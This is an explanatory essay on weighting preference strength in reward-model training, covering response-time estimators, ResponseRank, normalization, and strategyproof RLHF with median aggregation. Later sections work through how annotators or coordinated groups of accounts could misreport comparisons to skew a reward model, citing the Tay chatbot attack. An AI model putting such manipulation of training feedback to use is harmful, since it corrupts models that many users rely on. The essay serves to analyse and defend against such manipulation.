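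The test on real data used the same kind of choice as the 2025 paper. Ninety-eight participants made 13,793 choices between an amount from $0.50 to $9.50 today and $10 after a delay of one day to a year. The researchers drew up to 5,000 choices, ignored who had made them, and estimated how much weight people put on money and on delay. They compared the direction of the two estimated coefficients with a target, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. The new estimator reached about 0.998, an angle of about 3.6° from the target, while a pooled Bradley–Terry model leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994, or about 6.5°.

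The target was an average of 98 Bradley–Terry models, each fitted to one participant's choices. A participant's fitted coefficients are proportional to both their utilities and their threshold, so a cautious participant has more influence on the target than a hasty one with the same preferences. The researchers also penalized large coefficients, because some participants' choices might otherwise have produced infinite ones. The experiment shows that response times help to recover this average from anonymous data, but not that the average weighs people correctly. Echenique and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't establish identification.

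### What everyone has to share

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold and that the noise in the evidence has the same size for everyone. Echenique and colleagues compare the threshold assumption to assuming equal choice noise in the Bradley–Terry model.

This second assumption is easy to overlook because the noise is usually set to 1. In *Time will tell* (2018), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer write the noise as a separate parameter. If s is the size of the noise, the log-odds of a choice are 2bv/s². Multiplying v, b and s by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times, because the evidence follows the same path on a larger scale. Even unlimited data from one person therefore identifies only v/s and b/s. Choice noise combines a person's caution with the noise in their thinking. Response times can separate the two, but they still measure utility in units of the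 noise in that person's thinking.

Suppose that half of all users are like Ines and half are like Tom, and that their thresholds differ.

| | Utility gap | Threshold | Picks favorite | Average time | Estimated gap if b = 1 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, prefers the direct answer | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Tom, prefers the refusal | 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.41 |

In an appendix, Echenique and colleagues prove that when thresholds differ, their basic estimate of the threshold converges to the lowest one in the population, which is 1 here. Tom rarely answers fast enough to get a large weight under that threshold, so the estimator puts his gap at 0.41 instead of 2. The refusal is better by 0.5 on average, but the estimator scores the direct answer higher by 0.29. Ordinary pooled training would have correctly ranked the refusal higher, because 56% of the choices favor it.

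This error could systematically hurt people with more at stake, because they have a reason to think for longer. Joel, who has kidney disease, might check two answers about painkillers line by line, while Maya glances at them and clicks on the shorter one. If Joel's threshold is higher because he has more to lose, his caution makes his preference look weaker.

Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved differences in thresholds are "not harmless", though the error is small if all thresholds are close together. They suggest grouping annotators by something observable, such as task type, annotation interface or demographic category, and estimating one threshold for each group. If people like Ines and people like Tom were in separate groups, the method would recover gaps of 1 and 2, and the refusal would win.

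Even then, Tom's data would fit another description equally well. His utility gap and threshold could both be 1, the same as Ines's, if his noise were half of hers. Their preferences would then be equally strong, and the correct result would be a tie. Grouping can't show which description is right, because both imply the same choices and times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt a reward model to new types of people, also fixes one threshold and one noise level for everyone.

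The speed at which evidence accumulates may also depend on more than utility. *ResponseRank* notes that researchers often set this speed equal to the utility difference multiplied by a sensitivity parameter. If Tom thinks faster than Ines, his evidence will accumulate faster even when they care equally.

### Other reasons for a slow answer

In experiments with sums of money, participants can take in both options almost at once, but annotators may have to read several hundred words before deciding. Suppose Ines reads two responses in 60 seconds and decides in 5, while Tom reads them in 120 seconds and decides in 2. The recorded times are 65 and 122 seconds, so Tom looks less sure although he decided faster. Someone still learning English would also look unsure because of slow reading, however much the choice mattered to them.

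Echenique and colleagues show how to correct for reading time when it is the same for every person and every pair. Their usual threshold estimate then grows without limit as λ increases, but a version that combines λ, 4λ and 9λ recovers both the threshold and the reading time. They leave reading times that vary between people to future work. For long responses, they suggest adding a feature to the formula for v. This seems unlikely to solve the problem, because the sign of v determines which response a person tends to choose. A feature for the pair's total length would push people toward one response as the text got longer, instead of slowing them down whichever response they preferred.

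If an annotator answers the phone before clicking, the choice gets a weight close to zero, as if the annotator had abstained. Accidental fast clicks can do more damage, because the threshold estimate depends heavily on the fastest answers. Suppose a dataset has a million answers and a true threshold of 1.25, but one answer in a thousand has a recorded time of practically zero. The estimated threshold would also be close to zero. A developer could discard suspiciously fast answers, but would have to choose a cutoff to separate careless clicks from strong preferences.

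Older people tend to respond more slowly in timed tasks, partly because they are more cautious. With a single threshold for all ages, the method could underestimate the strength of their preferences. *ResponseRank* notes that fatigue, boredom, experience and pay also affect response times, and cites research suggesting that people sometimes deliberate longest over options they value highly but find hard to reconcile.

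The model can also be wrong about a single person who decides without interruption. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki note that its simple version predicts overly long response times when two options are close in value. One explanation is that people who remain undecided for a while conclude that the choice doesn't matter much and lower their threshold. In hard tasks, mistakes are also often faster than correct choices, although the simple model predicts that they take equally long. If either happens, the weights w(t) no longer average to v.

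### Ranking times instead of measuring them

*ResponseRank* makes the much weaker assumption that, among similar comparisons by one annotator, faster choices reflect stronger preferences. The method sorts comparisons into groups with the same annotator and similar text lengths, then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. It trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to comparisons higher in the ranking.

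If a group contains two comparisons, with a reward gap of g_1 for the faster one and g_2 for the slower one, the penalty is minus the logarithm of

e^g_1 / (e^g_1 + e^g_2 + 1) × e^g_2 / (e^g_2 + 1)

Each gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The 1s come from an artificial last item with a gap of zero, which is included so that the penalty reflects the direction of the choices. Gaps of 2 for the faster comparison and 1 for the slower give a penalty of 0.72, and swapping the gaps gives 1.53. With only one comparison in a group, the penalty is the same as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

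In simulations where some annotators were much faster than others, the method needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry fit to do equally well. When the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model, the method predicted 77.7% of choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for Bradley–Terry, which doesn't use response times, and 71.4% for a method that used raw times without adjusting for differences in speed.

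The method failed with the real response times in MultiPref, the dataset in which four people judged each pair of language model responses. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref and scored them on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

| How the method ranked comparisons by strength | Score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
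| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random. One likely reason is that the recorded time covers the whole annotation, including separate ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and a written justification. For a typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with how much the four annotators agreed, which the researchers used as a stand-in for strength of preference. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05.

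Agreement worked best, but it doesn't measure how much one person cares. If all four annotators clearly prefer the same response, the agreement score is 1. If one of them clearly prefers the other response, the score falls to 0.5, the same as if all four only slightly preferred the first. Using agreement to measure strength of preference would therefore tend to reduce the influence of comparisons where people's interests conflict.

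*ResponseRank* ranks response times within each annotator, so it never compares Ines's times with Tom's, but it still fits one reward function to both of them. Suppose they judge the same two pairs and prefer opposite responses in each. Ines's utility gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, while Tom's are 20 and 10. If each is faster on the pair with the larger gap, their rankings have the same order, and the penalty is lowest when all the rewards are equal. The method treats Tom's preferences as no stronger than Ines's, although they are a hundred times as strong. It therefore gives the two annotators equal weight, much as a rule based on ranks does.

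### What a dataset would have to record

Echenique and colleagues point out that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, although recording them would take little effort. MultiPref is an exception, but its times show that the total time spent on an annotation isn't enough to measure intensity. A useful dataset would record when both responses became visible and when the annotator first chose one, before any questions about the reasons for the choice or the strength of the preference. It would also record the length of each response, whether the annotator switched to another window, and how long they had been working. Showing the responses one at a time could help separate reading time from deciding time, though some annotators will decide while they read.

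One advantage of the 2026 estimator is that it works without data on who made each choice. But checking whether people share a threshold requires that data, or at least an anonymous code linking several choices by the same person. Some of those choices should be repeats of the same pair, so the developer can see how a person's accuracy and speed vary together.

A developer would still need a calibration task with known rewards, like the one Ghosal and colleagues used, to compare the noise in different people's thinking. The developer would also still have to assume that a point in that task is worth the same to everyone.

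## The incentive to exaggerate

If a developer gives more weight to stronger preferences, annotators have a reason to overstate theirs. An annotator can gain influence by choosing "much better" instead of "slightly better" under Nvidia's multipliers, or by clicking sooner under Echenique and colleagues' response-time weights. In the example of 70 people against 30, the multipliers corrected the pooled model because only the minority used the strongest label. If the majority also called every choice "much better", the multipliers would cancel out and the first response would win again.

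### Lying to a normalized sum

Normalization limits how much influence a person can have, but not how they distribute it across responses. Suppose Vera values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and a developer adds up everyone's range-normalized ratings. The other annotators' totals are 2.0 for A, 2.5 for B and 0.5 for C.

| Vera's report for A, B, C | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
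|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 | B |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | A |

Vera gets her favorite, which she values 0.4 more than B, by pretending that B is worthless to her. The group's true total is 0.1 lower than it would have been with B.

Under variance normalization she still gains by lying, but her best lie changes. An honest report gives her a normalized gap of 0.97 between A and B, and reporting 1, 0, 0 for A, B and C gives 2.12. Her best report is 1, 0, 0.5, because placing C halfway reduces the standard deviation and raises the gap to 2.45. With m responses, putting all the others halfway between A and B gives a gap of √(2m), or about 14 for 100 responses. A large reference set therefore lets a liar concentrate a lot of influence on one pair.

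Vera has to know that the contest is between A and B, because placing C halfway would backfire if C could win. Suppose instead that she thinks every pair is equally likely to be nearly tied. Her expected gain is then proportional to her reported gap times her true gap, averaged over all pairs. Among reports with the same standard deviation, this average is highest when the report is proportional to the truth, so under variance normalization she should be honest. Under range normalization she should report 1 for everything above her own average and 0 for everything below it. Her report would be 1, 1, 0, which overstates B instead of understating it. Annotators who see only the pairs a company sends them rarely know which responses are close to winning, so they would struggle to work out which false report would help them.

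### What people can report honestly

Suppose a developer asks for utilities on a common scale, and reporting 2u instead of u sometimes changes the outcome. A person with utilities u and a person with utilities 2u rank all lotteries over responses identically. Unless they are indifferent between the two outcomes, they both prefer the same one, so the person whose honest report leads to the other outcome gains by misreporting. Without payments, a rule under which no one gains by misreporting therefore has to ignore the overall scale, as *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) also requires. Joel can't credibly report that he has more at stake than Maya, because Maya could send the same report.

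When there are only two responses, a person's utilities show which one they prefer and by how much, but a rule that gives people reason to report honestly can use only which one they prefer. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) describes the resulting conflict between honest reporting, which permits only ordinal information, and efficiency, which requires the outcome to respond to intensity. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) traces the conflict to voters' incentive to exaggerate.

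A partial exception applies if honesty only has to be each person's best strategy on average, assuming everyone else is honest. Under this weaker requirement, *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) proves that with three or more people, some rules that use reported intensity and treat everyone alike can produce more expected welfare than any majority rule. But a person's average chance of getting their way still can't rise with the intensity they report, or everyone would report the maximum.

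With three or more responses, an honest rule can also use the relative sizes of one person's gaps, if exaggerating them has a cost. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, build on a rule of this kind called the quadratic lottery. It draws one person at random and looks at their range-normalized rating of their middle response. If the rating is m, the rule picks

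- their favorite with probability (4 − m²)/6
- their middle response with probability (1 + 2m)/6
- their least favorite with probability (1 − m)²/6

If the rule draws Vera and she honestly reports 0.6, the chances of her favorite, middle and least favorite responses are 61%, 37% and 3%, and her expected utility is 0.83. If she reports 0, her favorite's chance rises to 67%, but her least favorite's rises to 17%, and her expected utility falls to 0.77. So a rule can respond to intensity without rewarding exaggeration. But the quadratic lottery sometimes picks the drawn person's least favorite response, and it ignores everyone else's preferences.

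Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no rule that removes the incentive to misreport preferences can guarantee 94% of the highest total of range-normalized utilities. With three responses and many people, the best such rule that uses only rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1% of that total. A mixture of the quadratic lottery and a rule that picks a random person's favorite guarantees more than 66%, so using the intensity of preferences improves the guarantee slightly.

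### Exaggerating with comparisons

Annotators who only compare pairs can't state how strongly they prefer one option, but they can exaggerate a preference by picking the same option every time. Suppose Vera would normally pick A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If she always picks A instead, the gap in a reward model fitted only to her choices grows without limit unless regularization stops it.

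In a pooled fit, she can contribute at most one vote per comparison. In a hundred honest comparisons, she would pick A 73 times and B 27 times, a net contribution of 46 votes for A. Always picking A would raise this to 100. Someone who prefers A by 10 would already pick it almost every time, so they have almost nothing to gain by exaggerating.

Exaggeration in a pooled fit therefore mainly helps people with mild preferences. When the 70 people with mild preferences and the 30 with strong ones choose honestly, the first response gets 51.2% of the choices. If everyone always picks their favorite, it gets 70%, and its reward advantage grows from 0.05 to 0.85. The minority can't offset this by exaggerating too, because its choices were already almost perfectly consistent.

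It is debatable whether this counts as lying. An annotator who follows the instruction to pick the better response, and double-checks every answer, would produce the same data as Vera. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that such consistency leads to an honest rule if utility is linear in a response's features and the trained model chooses between pairs with the same mix as in the training data. Under these assumptions, pooled training gives everyone, on average, the same utility as drawing a random annotator for each pair and copying that person's choice. If annotators never waver, training amounts to a vote on each pair and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference, but the data also lose their only sign of how strong each preference is.

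A language model that always writes the highest-scoring response is easier to manipulate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that annotators can gain by misreporting when pooled training acts as a Borda count. Vera's honest comparisons give A two points, B one and C none. If she says that C beats B, A still has two points but B has none, which doubles A's lead over B in her part of the count. Misreporting would hurt her if the model ever had to choose between B and C, which is why it doesn't benefit her in Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting.

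### A model of strategic annotators

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k annotators who each judge n pairs chosen in advance. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Honest annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while strategic ones pick false weights and choose as someone with those weights would. By this definition, Vera misreports when she always picks A. The annotators care about the finished policy, and a training method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do.

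Kleine Buening and colleagues prove by example that adding up separately learned rewards is not strategyproof. In an adaptation of their example, Rosa cares only about accuracy and Sam only about warmth. A balanced response scores 0.5 on both, and a dry one scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth.

| | Balanced | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sam's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
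| Honest total | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Rosa's reward if she claims to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| New total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Rosa is indifferent to warmth, but she gets the dry response by pretending to dislike it. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the response that maximizes the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose Sam cares about both features equally, with coefficients of 0.5. The balanced response is then worth 0.5 to each of them, and the dry one only 0.375 to Sam, so the method should choose the balanced response. But Rosa's lie makes her look badly off under that response, so the method chooses the dry one.

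A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose 99 annotators each value an accurate response at 1, and one more gains 0.01 from an inaccurate response that happens to use British spelling, which nobody cares about. If this last annotator claims to value British spelling at 100, the inaccurate response wins, and the true total falls from 99 to 0.01. An annotator could make this claim through comparisons by always picking British spelling. But the lie works only if the developer accepts a reward a hundred times as large as anyone else's. Range or variance normalization would prevent it, although neither prevents Vera's lie.

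### The price of ruling manipulation out

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves only 1/k of the best possible total utility. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favorite worth 1, and all value the same compromise at 0.99 and everything else at about 0. The compromise has a total utility of 9.9, and each favorite has about 1. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance and has at least three possible outcomes must let one person dictate the result. A dictator would pick their own favorite, which achieves about a tenth of the best total.

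The proof has a gap for rules that use chance, as language models do. It relies on a later theorem by Allan Gibbard, which Kleine Buening and colleagues take to allow only mixtures of dictatorships and rules restricted to two fixed outcomes. As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen state the theorem, it also allows a rule that picks one person at random and tosses a coin between that person's top two responses. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule. In the example, it picks the compromise half of the time and achieves 55% of the best total on average. It would do badly if everyone ranked the compromise third, behind two favorites of their own, so the 1/k bound may still be right.

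Wojtowicz and colleagues examine how much welfare is lost under one strategyproof rule, which draws an annotator at random and follows that person's preference. Measuring utility relative to a coin toss, they prove that the rule can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people care strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees. In the example with the 70 people and the 30, the rule picks the first response 70% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin.

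The rule lost a limited share of welfare in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In the kidney and food datasets, people disagreed more about how much things mattered than about which direction was better. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much things mattered in units of choice noise, so they could have missed a minority with far more at stake.

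### Why a median resists exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the average of people's coefficients with the median. Suppose five annotators have coefficients of −3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 for humor.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | −0.38 | 0.2 |
| Last annotator claims 100 instead of 1 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| First annotator claims −300 instead of −3 | −59.8 | 0.2 |

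An annotator whose own value is above the median can change the median only by reporting a number below it, which moves the median further from that value. The reverse is true for annotators below the median.

The full method first fits a separate list of coefficients to each annotator's choices and works out which other lists are plausible given the limited data. It then takes the median coefficient across annotators for each feature and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable plausible medians. Kleine Buening and colleagues call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates in the first step.

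The analysis assumes that the language model can adjust the average amount of each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes a feature if its median coefficient is positive and minimizes it if the median is negative. In effect, annotators vote on each feature, and the method ignores how strong their preferences are. The annotator with a coefficient of −3 for humor has no more influence than the one with 0.2, although the average of the annotators' honest coefficients favors less humor.

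If features can't vary independently, exaggerating can again help an annotator. Suppose three annotators have coefficients of 1, 1 and 3 for accuracy and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 for warmth, and the only options are the balanced and dry responses. The medians are 1 and 0.6, so the balanced response wins by 0.8 to 0.75. The first annotator slightly prefers the dry one, and can raise the median for accuracy to 2 by claiming a coefficient of 2. The dry response then wins by 1.5 to 1.3. Real responses often involve such tradeoffs, since a more detailed answer is usually longer and a more cautious one is often less direct.

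Under the slider assumption, the method is exactly strategyproof if the developer knows the coefficients that annotators report. With finite data, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an annotator's gain from lying is at most about

constant × κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of pairs the annotator judges, and κ is larger if those pairs say little about some of the policies training could produce. Four times as many pairs halve the bound. Some incentive remains because estimation errors can make a small positive coefficient look negative. An annotator might exaggerate to prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it does no harm, since it makes the true direction of the preference easier to detect.

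They bound the loss in average utility by the sum of two terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). The second term grows with the number of annotators, k, so if k doubles, each person must judge four times as many pairs to keep that term the same. The first term, which shrinks as k grows, is supposed to cover the difference between the median and the average, but it does so only if the distribution of coefficients has the same median and mean. Like the sign estimator, the method would therefore pick the wrong response in the case of the 70 people and the 30, however many more people like them took part.

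### Who would exaggerate

These results describe what a selfish, well-informed annotator could gain by exaggerating, but they are not evidence that annotators do exaggerate. A contractor may never use the finished language model and usually doesn't know how the developer combines people's choices. If the company checks each contractor's answers against other people's, a contractor does better by guessing the majority view than by exaggerating.

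Unreliable answers, on the other hand, are well documented. In one of the datasets that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Carelessness is enough to explain that, but a contractor who did want to influence a model could have considerable power. For example, 53 workers made all the training comparisons for one set of Reddit summaries, an average of about 2% each.

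People who use a product have more reason to care about how it behaves, but each usually supplies a tiny share of the data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from ordinary users' comparisons and filtering or down-weighting those of poor quality. A check for carelessness may miss users who answer carefully but exaggerate.

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes adjusting each annotator's weight over time to encourage truthful feedback and find the most accurate annotator. The method worked well in simulations, but it suits questions with a correct answer better than matters of taste. Developers could also pay for truthful reports, using schemes reviewed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, although Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

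Organized groups can have both a motive to skew the result and enough votes to do it. Suppose a million comparisons split 51.2% to 48.8%, as in the example of the 70 people and the 30. A company or political campaign could reverse the result with 500 accounts that each cast 50 votes for the second response. Groups have deliberately corrupted a chatbot before. In March 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day of its release and blamed a coordinated attack. The attackers exploited how Tay responded to messages, not a reward model trained on comparisons.

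Strategyproofness offers little protection against coordinated groups. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* points out that even the strongest form of strategyproofness only ensures that a single person can't gain by lying. Taking the median stops one person from gaining by claiming a coefficient of 100, but it doesn't stop a group with enough accounts to outvote everyone else.

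A developer can therefore trust contractors' reports of intensity more than those from visitors to an open website. But the main reason contractors have little incentive to lie is that they have little at stake, so their reports are a poor guide to how much a response matters to someone like Joel.
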